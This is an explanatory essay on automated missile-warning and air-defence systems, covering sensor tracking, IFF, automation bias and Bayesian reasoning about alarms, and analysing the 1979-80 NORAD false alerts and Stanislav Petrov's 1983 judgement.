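# Automated warning and targeting systems in time-critical military decisions

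## How warning and targeting systems work, and how operators can err

Early-warning and air-defence systems are networks of sensors, computers and people that help commanders decide whether to respond to missiles and aircraft. Early-warning systems use satellites and radars to detect missile launches and report them to commanders. Air-defence systems work at shorter range and also direct weapons, usually missiles, at what their radar detects. Both sometimes produce false alarms, which are reports of threats that do not exist. The person who receives a report may have only minutes or seconds to decide whether to believe it.

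Automated warning and targeting systems can be right or wrong, so operators cannot rely on a rule of always trusting or always doubting them. In September 1983, a Soviet officer correctly judged a satellite report of American missiles to be false. In 1988, the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, although the ship's system had recorded it as climbing. In 2003, American crews of the Patriot air-defence missile shot down coalition aircraft that Patriot had misclassified. Judging these decisions requires knowing something about where a report comes from and how much an alarm proves.

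### From sensor to commander

A report begins when a sensor detects something, such as the heat of a rocket's exhaust in the case of an infrared satellite, or the echo of a radio pulse in the case of radar. At that moment nobody knows what the object is. *Avoiding Fratricide* (1993), by the US Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment, gives the example of a small blob in a thermal sight that might be an enemy tank or a large warm rock. (Fratricide is the military term for an attack on one's own or allied forces.) Ordinary radar has the same problem with aircraft. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, the next chapter of the same study, explains that a pulse lasting a microsecond is about 300 metres long, far too long to resolve the shape of an aeroplane. An airliner and a bomber can therefore both appear as blobs.

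The computer then links successive detections into a track, its record of one detected object, with a number, position, speed and assigned identity. A track's history is often the best available evidence of what the object is. If a surveillance radar has followed an aircraft up from an enemy airfield, few people would dispute that it is an enemy. But a track can break when the aircraft passes behind a mountain or flies so close to another that the radar cannot separate them. When a distinct echo returns, nothing in it shows which aircraft it came from, so the correct identity of one aircraft can end up attached to another.

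Classification assigns an identity to an object. Some of the evidence comes from the object itself. For instance, the spinning fan blades of a jet engine shift the frequency of a radar echo in a way that certain radars can measure. This identifies the engine but not the aircraft, and the Boeing 757 airliner shares an engine with the C-17 military transport. The rest of the evidence is circumstantial, such as the aircraft's speed, altitude and direction, and which other aircraft are nearby. Crews treat an aircraft as hostile if it flies in formation with one they have already identified as hostile, an inference they call "guilt by association". The inference is usually correct, but it would also classify a friendly fighter chasing an enemy as hostile.

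The operator sees a symbol on a display, and the symbol can be wrong, incomplete or late. Patriot batteries in the early 1990s could not establish on their own that an aircraft was hostile. They depended on higher headquarters for that information, and in a large battle, heavy traffic could saturate the data links and delay it. An operator can also misread a correct display.

Feeling threatened or having just been attacked can change how operators identify targets and decide whether to fire. According to *Avoiding Fratricide*, a shooter who feels secure will wait to be certain that a target is an enemy, while one who feels in immediate danger may fire unless highly confident that it is not. In training exercises, air-defence gunners who had just been attacked by "hostile" aircraft were much more likely to judge the next aircraft hostile than gunners who had just watched a friendly one pass,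 although nobody had taught them to do this. Some of this shift may be sensible, since one attacker makes a second more likely, but the exercises do not show whether the gunners shifted by the right amount.

The operator reports to a commander, who applies rules of engagement, the standing instructions on when to treat a target as hostile and when to fire. These rules specify in advance what to do when it is unclear whether a target is hostile. During hostilities, the US Navy required an aircraft approaching a carrier to show that it was friendly or at least harmless, because a single attacker getting through could do enormous damage. Forces defending a wide area with several layers of defence presumed that an aircraft was not hostile unless there was evidence that it was, because a later layer could still stop an intruder that the first had let pass. The commander usually has less of the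 original evidence than anyone else in the chain. A headquarters that receives a finished classification is in much the same position as an artillery battery that accepts a forward observer's identification of a target and cannot confirm it.

In almost all of the past fratricide incidents that the Office of Technology Assessment reviewed, someone deliberately fired at a target they had misidentified. Mechanical malfunction alone explained very few. Equipment could still have contributed to the misidentifications, because correct information at any stage could have stopped the shot. In one computer simulation of land combat, either perfect knowledge of the battlefield or perfect identification equipment was enough to eliminate fratricide.

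### Identification friend or foe

A radar can detect an aircraft without its cooperation, but identification friend or foe (IFF) needs the aircraft to reply. An interrogator, whose antenna points the same way as the radar's, sends a coded radio query towards the target. A transponder on the aircraft transmits a coded reply, and the system matches that reply to the radar echo by direction. Civil air traffic control works the same way. European Security & Defence's *Identification Friend or Foe* (2022) explains that, on a controller's screen, the radar alone supplies location and heading, and the reply adds identity and altitude.

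In the Mark XII standard, which American forces adopted during the Cold War, an ordinary query is a pair of pulses, and the gap between them determines what the transponder sends back. A gap of 8 microseconds brings one of 4,096 identity codes, and a gap of 21 microseconds brings the altitude. Airliners and military aircraft both use the identity mode, so a reply in it does not by itself show which kind of aircraft sent it. Military transponders also have an encrypted mode, in which they ignore any query without a valid code, so that an enemy's query does not make them reveal the aircraft's position. The older encrypted mode, Mode 4, changed its code once a day. Its successor, Mode 5, changes it every few seconds, as Asia Times reported, and the Pentagon told its forces to convert by June 2020.

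A valid encrypted reply is good evidence of a friend, though an enemy may be able to record or guess one. A missing reply is much weaker evidence of an enemy, because airliners have no encrypted mode and a friendly transponder may have broken down or may hold an out-of-date code. An enemy may also be jamming the frequency. Pilots sometimes switch the transponder off. Several told the Office of Technology Assessment that they had done so over Vietnam as soon as they entered enemy airspace, because they feared the replies would reveal them. The interrogator can also be at fault. DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, noted deficiencies in Mode 5 interrogation by Patriot and by Aegis, the Navy's shipborne air-defence system, in *Mark XIIA Mode 5 Identification Friend or Foe (IFF)*, part of its report for fiscal 2014. The details are classified. The equipment can identify only friends,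 so anything that fails to answer remains unknown, and the rules of engagement determine what happens to it.

### Who decides to fire

Engineers use the term "supervisory control" when a machine does the task and a person monitors it and may intervene. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory report on air defence, reproduces a ten-step scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. The scale runs from a computer that offers no help to one that acts alone and ignores the operator. Most military cases fall in the middle, where the machine may suggest an action and leave the rest to the person, carry out its suggestion once the person approves, or give the person a limited time to veto the action before it proceeds.

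A human can prevent the shot under either approval or veto, but if the human does nothing, whether from doubt, distraction or lack of time, the weapon fires only under veto. Patriot has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode, and its operators can switch between them during a battle. In both Gulf wars, crews used the automatic mode against ballistic missiles, with a person monitoring. Approval can become a formality, because an operator with ten seconds and only the machine's own symbol to go on can add very little to the machine's classification.

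Monitoring an automated system is hard. Hawley and colleagues cite research in which even highly motivated people struggled to keep watching a source for more than about half an hour when little was happening. When automation handles moment-to-moment control, operators tend to notice abnormal events later and take longer to act on them. Their skills also fade, so an operator who must take over in an emergency may be out of practice.

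American policy leaves the choice of mode fairly open. Under the Pentagon's directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator. The Department of Defense asks that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz (2025) points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the directive does not require a human "in the loop", although officials and commentators often say it does. A newer difficulty is that much of the technology is no longer attached to a weapon. A decision-support system, for example, is software that processes information and recommends a judgement or action to a person, who decides. In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, Bondar and Mande argue that software which selects targets and directs force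 should count as an autonomous weapon system in its own right once it can do so without a human operator.

### Four outcomes, two errors

In any mode where the machine gives an output and a person can decline to act on it, there are four possible outcomes.

| | The person follows the output | The person rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **The output is correct** | Correct advice followed | Correct advice rejected (the error of algorithm aversion) |
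| **The output is wrong** | Wrong advice followed (the error of automation bias) | Wrong advice rejected (a justified or a lucky override) |

Automation bias means following a machine's wrong output (an error of commission) or missing a problem because the machine did not report it (an error of omission). Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) use these terms in *What is Human in Judgment*, an experiment with cadets at the US military academy at West Point. The table has no cell for errors of omission, because in those cases the machine gives no alert to follow or reject. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's correct output in favour of one's own judgement. People sometimes do this even when they have evidence that the machine is more reliable than they are. An override is any human decision, right or wrong, not to act as the system's output indicates.

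The table classifies decisions by their results, which don't show whether the operator reasoned well. An operator who approves every target without looking will approve many correct ones, and the results of those approvals won't distinguish that operator from a careful colleague. Someone who dismisses a false alarm out of disbelief or fear of the consequences would have dismissed a real one for the same reasons. A person can also weigh everything on the screen sensibly and still be wrong because the information on it was wrong. If standing orders tell the crew to act on the machine's classification, a crew that does so is obeying orders, and Kahn and colleagues make an exception for such orders when they attribute over-reliance to human error. To call an act biased, one has to know what the person could see, what they had been told about the system, and how much time they had to check.

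### What an alarm is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives a measure of how far an alarm ought to move the person who receives it. It is simplest in terms of odds:

*odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × likelihood ratio*

The odds are the probability that the threat is real divided by the probability that it is not. The likelihood ratio is the probability of this alarm if there is a threat divided by its probability if there is none. The odds before the alarm come from the base rate, which is how common real threats are among everything the system observes.

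Suppose a detector raises the alarm for 99% of real threats and 1% of harmless objects, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 99. If one object in a thousand is a real threat, the odds that an object is a threat are 1 to 999 before an alarm and 99 to 999, or roughly 1 to 10, after one. Among 100,000 objects, the detector would catch 99 of the 100 threats and flag 999 of the 99,900 harmless objects. About ten in eleven of its alarms would therefore be false, even though most people would call the detector accurate.

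An officer who dismissed every alarm from the detector would therefore be right ten times in eleven, but would also dismiss every real attack it caught. An alarm raises the odds of a threat 99-fold, which is ample reason to look harder, though it may not be reason to shoot. The threshold for acting should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. In a war where half of all objects were hostile, alarms from the same detector would be right 99 times in 100. To interpret an alarm, the operator therefore needs some idea of what share of objects are hostile, which the screen does not show and a crisis can change overnight.

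By the same arithmetic, a silent transponder is weak evidence that an aircraft is hostile. *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (Ralston, 1999), a study for the Pentagon's missile-defence planners, gives an example with made-up figures in which 90% of hostile aircraft and 40% of friendly ones fail to answer an IFF query. The likelihood ratio is 2.25, so if one aircraft in ten is hostile, silence raises the probability of an enemy only from 10% to 20%. The Office of Technology Assessment had already concluded that where American forces dominate the air, an unidentified aircraft picked at random is probably friendly, and a failure to answer probably does not justify firing.

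More evidence helps, because the likelihood ratios of separate sources multiply. Ralston's example also uses visual observation, automatic recognition of the aircraft's type, and reports over a data network. If all three indicate "hostile" and the transponder is silent, the combined ratio is 270. Yet if 99% of the aircraft in the area are friendly, the chance that this one is friendly is still more than one in four. No combination of readings justified the label "hostile" at that percentage, given how serious Ralston assumed each kind of mistake to be.

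Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the sources do not share errors. A lookout with binoculars can independently confirm an IFF reading because the sighting does not depend on the aircraft's transponder. But a report over a data network may have begun as someone else's IFF query, in which case an operator who counts both the report and the IFF reading has counted one observation twice. Even mediocre sources are valuable if they do not share the first source's errors. When Ralston added three more imperfect but independent sources to the original four, and set each system to catch half of the hostile aircraft, the share of friendly aircraft wrongly labelled hostile fell from about 1% to about 0.2%.

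## The American false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980

The American missile-warning network relied on two kinds of sensor that were unlikely to make the same error, heat-sensing satellites and ground radars. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes this "dual phenomenology", as the military called it, as a critical feature of the design. Other hot objects on the ground or in the air can resemble a rocket motor in infrared, but they are unlikely to look like a missile on radar as well. *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987) explains that NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that ran the warning centre, therefore required an independent system such as radar to confirm an attack.

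Confirming an attack with a second sensor takes time. Satellites detect a launch almost at once, but the northern radars might not detect an intercontinental missile from the Soviet Union until halfway through its flight of about 30 minutes. A lack of radar detections in the first 15 minutes is therefore only weak evidence against an intercontinental attack. A lack of satellite detections is much stronger evidence, because working satellites would almost certainly detect a mass launch. Radar would detect missiles fired from submarines near the coast within minutes, but those missiles would also arrive much sooner.

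At Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, NORAD collected the data from every sensor and sent its analysis to three other command posts: the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles; the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon; and an alternate centre in Maryland. The satellites and the radars that watched for submarine missiles also sent data directly to all four posts. An officer at SAC could therefore check NORAD's computers by comparing their report of a submarine attack with the sensors' own data. Comparing the NORAD displays at SAC and the Pentagon did not provide an independent check, because a single fault at Cheyenne Mountain could make false missiles appear on both.

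### How many warnings went further

When the data looked like a possible launch, duty officers at the four posts held a missile display conference by telephone. If the threat still seemed possible, a threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and took the first steps to protect American forces. A missile attack conference would then bring in the president.

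Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine display conferences in 1979 and another 78 that officers held to evaluate possible threats to North America. For the first half of 1980, they counted 2,159 and 69. Over those eighteen months there were four threat assessment conferences, about one for every 960 display conferences of both kinds, and nobody had ever convened a missile attack conference.

*NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, gives a different total because it lists a fifth threat assessment conference, on 6 June 1980. This appears to be a mistake. *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo the president's staff wrote that day, says the alarm stayed below the level of a threat assessment conference.

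Two of the four conferences concerned real objects. On 3 October 1979 a radar detected an old rocket body about to fall out of orbit and generated a false report of a submarine-launched missile. The Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at four in the morning. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), he told Brzezinski that the call had made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes he had left. The other conference, in March 1980, concerned missiles that Soviet forces had launched from the Kuril Islands in training. The possible path of one took in Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that the conference ended after five minutes, once officers had established that the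 missiles' impact points were in Kamchatka. Confirming the launch with a second kind of sensor would not have settled the case, because officers needed to know where the missiles were going.

The counts depend heavily on what qualifies as a false alarm. Brzezinski (1978), in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit*, told President Carter that there had been only seven since 1960, so he must have been using a much narrower definition. The count of routine conferences also excludes the computers' own errors, because every routine conference followed either a real sensor detection or a change to the sensors. NORAD kept no record of false messages from its computers and communications equipment before June 1980, and its spokesmen could only estimate that there were two or three a year. Such errors caused the two remaining threat assessment conferences.

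### 9 November 1979

Shortly before nine in the morning, displays at the command posts showed a massive Soviet attack. The National Security Archive puts the total at 1,400 missiles, and NORAD's display showed more than 200 of them coming from submarines. The attack was a test scenario that had entered the live warning system, which automatically passed it on to the other command centres. Forden notes in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that it looked like a coherent attack. NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that it was false.

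Harold Brown, the defence secretary, described what happened next in a memorandum to Carter, which Odom (1979) forwarded with *NORAD False Alarm*. Within sixty seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed that the warning did not match the data they received directly from the sensors. People at NORAD began to notice this about a minute into the alarm. The satellites and radars were working, but the satellites had detected no launches and the radars had found no submarine missiles. A threat assessment conference judged the attack spurious less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way eight minutes after the test data first appeared, so the two accounts may refer to different moments.

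By then ten fighters had taken off. So had the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. Forden adds that the crews of Minuteman intercontinental missiles received a preliminary warning. Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered increased alert measures for any American nuclear forces. Brown was closer to the events, though he also had an interest in reassuring the president.

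According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), test software had moved into the live display in a way that nobody could explain, so newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape were a distortion. After a four-month investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing but was refused for lack of funds.

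### June 1980

In the following summer's alarms, by contrast, the command posts disagreed with one another, and NORAD's own screen never showed any missiles. The figures below come from Brown's memo to Carter (Department of Defense, *False Missile Alert*, 1980) and a NORAD talking paper (Budura, *3/6 June False Indications*, 1980).

| | SAC | Pentagon | Alternate centre | NORAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
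| **28 May** | 2,020 missiles | None | 9,000 missiles | None |
| **3 June** | 2, then 200 submarine missiles; later 2,020 intercontinental missiles | 200 submarine missiles; later 220 intercontinental missiles | None | None |
| **6 June** | 2,000 intercontinental missiles | 6 missiles | 2,020 missiles | None |

The display of 28 May lasted six seconds, and nobody raised an alert. The alarm of 3 June began at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time. SAC staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Less than two minutes after the first display, SAC's duty controller nevertheless sent the bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start the engines. There were about 100 B-52 crews, according to Borning. When the screen cleared, SAC told the crews to shut the engines down but stay on board.

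Six minutes after the first display, missiles reappeared on the screen at SAC. After twelve minutes they appeared on the Pentagon's screen, and the duty officer there convened a display conference. The screen then showed 220 intercontinental missiles, all of which had supposedly landed already.

By this time every command post was convinced that the data were false. Brown later told Carter that the right people had recognised the error within two or three minutes. According to Hart and Goldwater, the command posts were convinced because the sensors had detected nothing, the displays followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different things. Yet the Pentagon's duty officer escalated to a threat assessment conference, apparently to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat, but the conference itself set off further alert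 steps. The Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no threat, and stayed up for several hours. The national command aircraft had taxied into position earlier, but a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to Brown records that the senior watch officer held it there.

The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display, and SAC's alert ended a minute later. Borning writes that the alert was cancelled after three minutes and 12 seconds, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's memo, written four days after the event.

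Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report some 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected no launches. This probably happened on 3 June 1980, the date Kimball gives. The National Security Archive's 2012 account placed it in November 1979, and Gates blamed exercise tapes, which fits the November alarm, but that alarm came at about nine in the morning. If Gates's account is right, Brzezinski believed in the attack for longer than the duty officers, who could see the sensor data while he relied on telephone reports.

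On 6 June the error recurred while NORAD was running the same equipment in the same configuration to try to reproduce it. SAC again ordered its crews to start engines. This time NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the warning, and the conference stayed at the lowest level. SAC still took 17 minutes to end its alert.

### The fault and the repairs

Investigators traced the June alarms to a 46-cent chip in a communications device. NORAD tested its lines by continuously sending the other posts a message in the same format as an attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The faulty chip randomly replaced some of the zeros with 2s. This does not obviously explain the false counts of 9,000 missiles on 28 May or six on 6 June. Brown admitted in August that nobody knew what had physically gone wrong in the chip.

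In that August memo, the Department of Defense's *False Alerts* (1980), Brown blamed two other weaknesses. The software had too little error checking to stop corrupted messages, and NORAD's staff, who were best qualified to spot the error, were the only ones who could not see what they were sending. They assumed the other posts had the same picture they did. Brown thought fixing any one of the three problems beforehand would have prevented the alarms or ended them sooner.

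NORAD changed the test message so that it no longer resembled a warning. It also added a display of its outgoing messages, with an alarm that sounded whenever a real warning went out, and began adding stronger error-detecting codes. The command posts kept a voice line open at all times. The Air Force spent $16 million on a separate test facility to prevent a repeat of the November 1979 false warning.

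SAC also changed its standing orders, which had required its duty officer to alert the bomber force on any indication of attack. Under the new rule, the officer waited until NORAD expressed confidence in the warning or a sensor reported missiles directly. This was still weaker than requiring two kinds of sensor, but starting bombers' engines is a much smaller step than firing missiles, and SAC could reverse it.

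These repairs dealt with the faults that NORAD had found. In testimony in 1985, GAO reported that false events had not stopped.

### Rejecting the warning while preparing for it

In the terms of the previous section, these were justified overrides, and fairly ordinary ones. Several people at different posts checked the warning against the sensors, talked to each other and followed a procedure they used thousands of times a year. None of them had to decide alone, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov would in 1983.

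Conditions in both years made the warnings easier to recognise as false. The sensors were working and detected no missiles, and the false data in June 1980 were absurd. In 1979, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, low tension between the superpowers made officers sceptical from the start. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose argument the National Security Archive summarises, thinks a crisis or a simultaneous Soviet missile test could have made them more nervous. During a test, the sensors would also have detected real missiles.

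SAC also had good reason to prepare the bombers before anyone had resolved the doubt, because it no longer kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air and an attack could destroy them on their runways. Brown (1980) argued in *False Missile Alerts* that the crews therefore had to respond to any warning, however unlikely. That threshold is defensible when a false alarm wastes some fuel and a missed attack means losing the bomber force. It is harder to defend for 6 June, when NORAD was deliberately running a configuration known to produce false warnings. SAC also adopted the stricter rule within weeks, which suggests that the old one was less necessary than Brown claimed.

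Borning worried most that Soviet commanders might see American forces preparing during a false alarm and raise their own readiness, which would then alarm the Americans. Pentagon officials said they had seen no such response in June, but would not rule out that another false alarm could cause one. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had already complained to Carter about the November alarm, calling it "fraught with a tremendous danger".

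Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had come nowhere near nuclear war, because people had correctly judged the false data and prevented anything irrevocable. But GAO told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The evidence supports the senators on nuclear launch, since nobody came close to deciding on one. GAO has the better case on smaller steps, because aircraft took off in both years in response to a computer error.

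The officers at the consoles had been good at recognising bad data, but there had been "an air of confusion" afterwards. Senators Hart and Goldwater asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray and erroneous messages. Brown had a similar fear, and told Carter that he was determined not to let repeated false alarms lead anyone to ignore a real one.

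## The Soviet false alarm of September 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false. American duty officers had reached the same conclusion about their own alarms in 1979 and 1980, but they could compare a computer's output with satellites and radars that had detected nothing. Petrov's false report came from the satellite system itself, and no ground radar could have confirmed or refuted it in the first few minutes.

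### The Oko satellites

Petrov's centre ran a satellite system called Oko, an archaic Russian word for "eye". Each satellite followed a long, narrow orbit. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) puts its altitude at between about 600 and 39,700 kilometres. A satellite moves slowest near the highest point of its orbit, so each one could watch the American missile fields from above northern Europe for about six hours a day, and continuous coverage took at least four. The design allowed for nine, and the Soviet Union had seven in place by 1982, when Oko formally went on duty.

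The satellites watched the missile fields from the side, looking across them at the edge of the Earth's disc. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that this angle made missiles easier to distinguish from sunlit clouds. The hot gas behind a rocket and sunlight reflected from clouds are both bright in infrared, and a satellite looking straight down has to tell them apart. Seen from the side, a missile soon rises above the Earth's rim and stands out against black space. The satellites probably also had filters that admitted only narrow infrared bands in which hot water vapour and carbon dioxide shine brightly. Cold air absorbs light in the same bands, so most of the sunlight reflected from low clouds would never reach the satellite. The air also hid a missile until it had climbed at least 10 kilometres, which delayed detection by about a minute.

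Each satellite sent its images in real time to the control centre at Serpukhov-15, about 70 kilometres south-west of Moscow. Computers there analysed the data and raised an alarm when a signal met their criteria for a launch. Staff could also view the satellite's images directly.

Forden and colleagues worked out that when the alarm sounded on 26 September, a line from the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana would have pointed straight at the sun. Sunlight from beyond the missile field could then glance off high clouds towards the satellite. Clouds normally scatter light in every direction, but at this angle they can reflect many times more of it one way, and high clouds have little air above them to absorb the glare. Arms Control Wonk (2008) suggested that such a reflection could resemble a series of launches if the sun lit up separate thunderheads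 along a storm front in turn.

The clouds' role is inferred from the geometry, but a Soviet commission reportedly reached a compatible finding that the software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting, according to Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. Engineers later changed the software. In 1984 the Soviet Union also began keeping a satellite in a fixed position over the Atlantic, from which it could watch the same missile fields. A reflection that dazzled one satellite was unlikely to dazzle another elsewhere at the same moment, so the new satellite provided some of the independent confirmation that Petrov had lacked.

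### The autumn of 1983

Three weeks before the alarm, Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. The dead included 63 Americans, among them a member of Congress (Sweeney 2022, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*). US-Soviet relations were already bad. In March, President Reagan had given his "evil empire" speech and announced a programme to build space weapons against missiles (Korducki 2025, *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*). The United States was also preparing to deploy new nuclear missiles in Europe, and NATO was planning Able Archer, a November exercise that Soviet leaders feared might be cover for a real attack.

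All of this gave a Soviet officer reason to think an attack more likely than in a normal year, though it did not make one likely. Soviet planners expected a nuclear war to grow out of a long crisis or a conventional war, and in September 1983 the two sides were very hostile but not fighting. According to Podvig, Petrov doubted the alarm partly because a surprise attack seemed improbable even in such a tense period.

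### What Petrov did

Petrov, 44, was an engineer as well as a duty officer. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was deputy head of the department of combat algorithms and spent most of his time refining Oko's software. He also regularly commanded the centre for 12-hour shifts to keep up with how the system behaved.

Shortly after midnight a siren sounded and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". In an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov remembered sitting still for a few seconds and staring at it. The computer gave the alert its highest reliability rating. About a minute later, by his account, the siren sounded for a second missile, then for a third, a fourth and a fifth, and the message changed from a launch to a missile strike. The crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but the operators checking the satellite's picture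 could not see any missiles.

Sources differ on what Petrov's duties were. Forden and colleagues wrote that his centre had to validate a satellite warning before forwarding it. In his later paper, Podvig concludes that the computers had probably already sent the alarm to the General Staff, the military's top headquarters, and that Petrov's task was to tell the next command post whether to believe it. Petrov told the BBC that his instructions were to decide by the computer's readout, and that the operators who saw no missiles were only a support service. According to Russia Matters, he had ten minutes to decide. Petrov said there was no set limit, but he knew that any time he took left less for the country's leaders.

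Accounts also disagree about whether Petrov reported anything. Sweeney writes that he decided not to notify his superiors, and Forden and colleagues write that he "took no action". The BBC article first says that he decided not to report the launches, then says that he telephoned headquarters to report a system malfunction. Podvig and Korducki both write that he reported the alarm as false. Most of this disagreement is probably about what counts as a report. Petrov did not tell anyone that an attack was under way, and the better evidence is that he told headquarters the alarm was false. If the computers had already forwarded the warning, he could not have withheld it. Forden and colleagues themselves thought that the General Staff had been calling him for more information.

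Nobody has established when Petrov made his call, which matters for judging his reasons. He told the BBC that he knew he had been right 23 minutes later, when nothing had happened. An intercontinental missile takes 25 to 30 minutes to arrive. If he was counting from his call, he made it roughly two to seven minutes after the first supposed launch, but if he was counting from the siren, he could have made it later. He may also have made up his mind before the system reported the other four missiles. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* (2016), he suspected an error from the start and kept to that view as the system reported more launches.

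### Five missiles

Petrov's best-known reason was the size of the attack. His training had taught him to expect hundreds of missiles. "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles," he told the Washington Post in 1999, in an interview that Sweeney quotes.

The likelihood ratio measures how much the small number of missiles should have counted as evidence. It is the probability that a real attack would appear on the screen as about five missiles, divided by the probability that a false alarm would. If one American attack in a hundred would open with so few missiles, and half of all false alarms would show so few, the ratio is 0.01 divided by 0.5, or 1 to 50. An officer who thought an attack and a false alarm equally likely when the siren sounded should then have lowered the estimated probability of an attack to about 2% after seeing the number of missiles.

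These figures are invented, and the one in a hundred is easy to dispute, because an attacker might first use a few missiles to destroy the enemy's leaders or blind its radars before the main attack. Forden and colleagues take this possibility seriously in their account of a 1995 alarm, when a Norwegian research rocket looked on Russian radar like a single American submarine-launched missile, which might have been sent ahead to blind the radars. If one attack in ten would begin this way, the ratio is 1 to 5 and the chance of an attack is about 17%, which is far too high to ignore.

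However, missiles from Montana would have been a strange choice for such a strike. They would have launched in view of satellites built to detect them and taken nearly half an hour to arrive, while missiles from submarines close to the Soviet coast could have arrived much sooner. Five missiles from one base would better fit an accidental or unauthorised launch. Petrov would have been wrong to dismiss that possibility, although Podvig thinks Soviet leaders might have chosen not to retaliate for a single missile, or even a single nuclear explosion, assuming it was an accident.

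The count of five missiles also covered only launches from American soil, because Oko's designers had deliberately left submarine missiles out of its scope. Hundreds more could have been on their way from the sea without appearing on the screen, and only the ground radars could rule that out.

The low missile count was stronger evidence of a false alarm after Petrov had waited a few minutes than it was at the first siren. One missile might be the first of hundreds, but an attacker who wanted to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos would have to launch those hundreds close together. Each minute that the count stayed at five therefore made a massive attack less likely. But not all false alarms show a small attack. In November 1979, American screens had falsely shown a massive one, and Petrov's rule would have given no reason to doubt it.

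### A system he had reason to distrust

Only seven of Oko's first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, worked for more than 100 days. The satellites carried a self-destruct device that went off if they lost contact with the ground, and Podvig counts 11 out of 31 that blew themselves up this way before engineers removed the devices in 1983. These explosions have little direct bearing on Petrov's alarm, because a destroyed satellite cannot report a false launch. The software problems are more relevant, and Petrov worked on that software himself.

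False alarms had come from other parts of the Soviet system too. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East ran its computer in training mode to show a visiting party official how the equipment worked, without telling his superiors. The simulated attack from China reached every higher command post, including the General Staff's, and the early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. In March 1979, a site processed the path of an American missile used for calibration as if it were real. Podvig concludes from such cases that operators widely considered the warning systems unreliable and interpreted ambiguous signals accordingly.

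A high rate of false alarms lowers the likelihood ratio of every alarm, so Petrov was right to start out sceptical. But this scepticism applied equally to real and false alarms, so he could not use it to tell which kind this was and had reason to look for other evidence.

Petrov also told the BBC that the alert was suspiciously strong, because the supposed missile had passed all 28 or 29 of the system's checks. A real missile should pass them too, so this was a good reason for doubt only if real launches usually failed a few. Petrov was better placed than most officers to know whether they did, but nobody else can assess his argument without figures from Soviet tests.

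The visual check was better evidence because a person looking at the picture had some chance of telling glare from a rising missile. The operators saw no missile. Their check was only partly independent of the alarm, because the picture came from the same satellite system and the conditions that confused the software might also have hidden a real plume. Still, apart from the missile count, it was the only observation available in the first minutes that could help distinguish a real attack from a false alarm.

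### When radar could have seen anything

Russia Matters, Korducki and Physics Today all add that ground radar showed no sign of an attack. Whether this was a good reason to doubt the alarm depends on when Petrov made his call.

Like the American radars, the Soviet ones could detect an intercontinental missile only well into its flight. Forden and colleagues estimate that they would have given Soviet leaders at most 15 minutes' warning, compared with perhaps 30 from the satellites. For at least the first 10 to 15 minutes, then, the radars would have detected nothing whether the missiles were real or not. The lack of a radar detection during that time had a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it should not have changed anyone's judgment of whether the attack was real.

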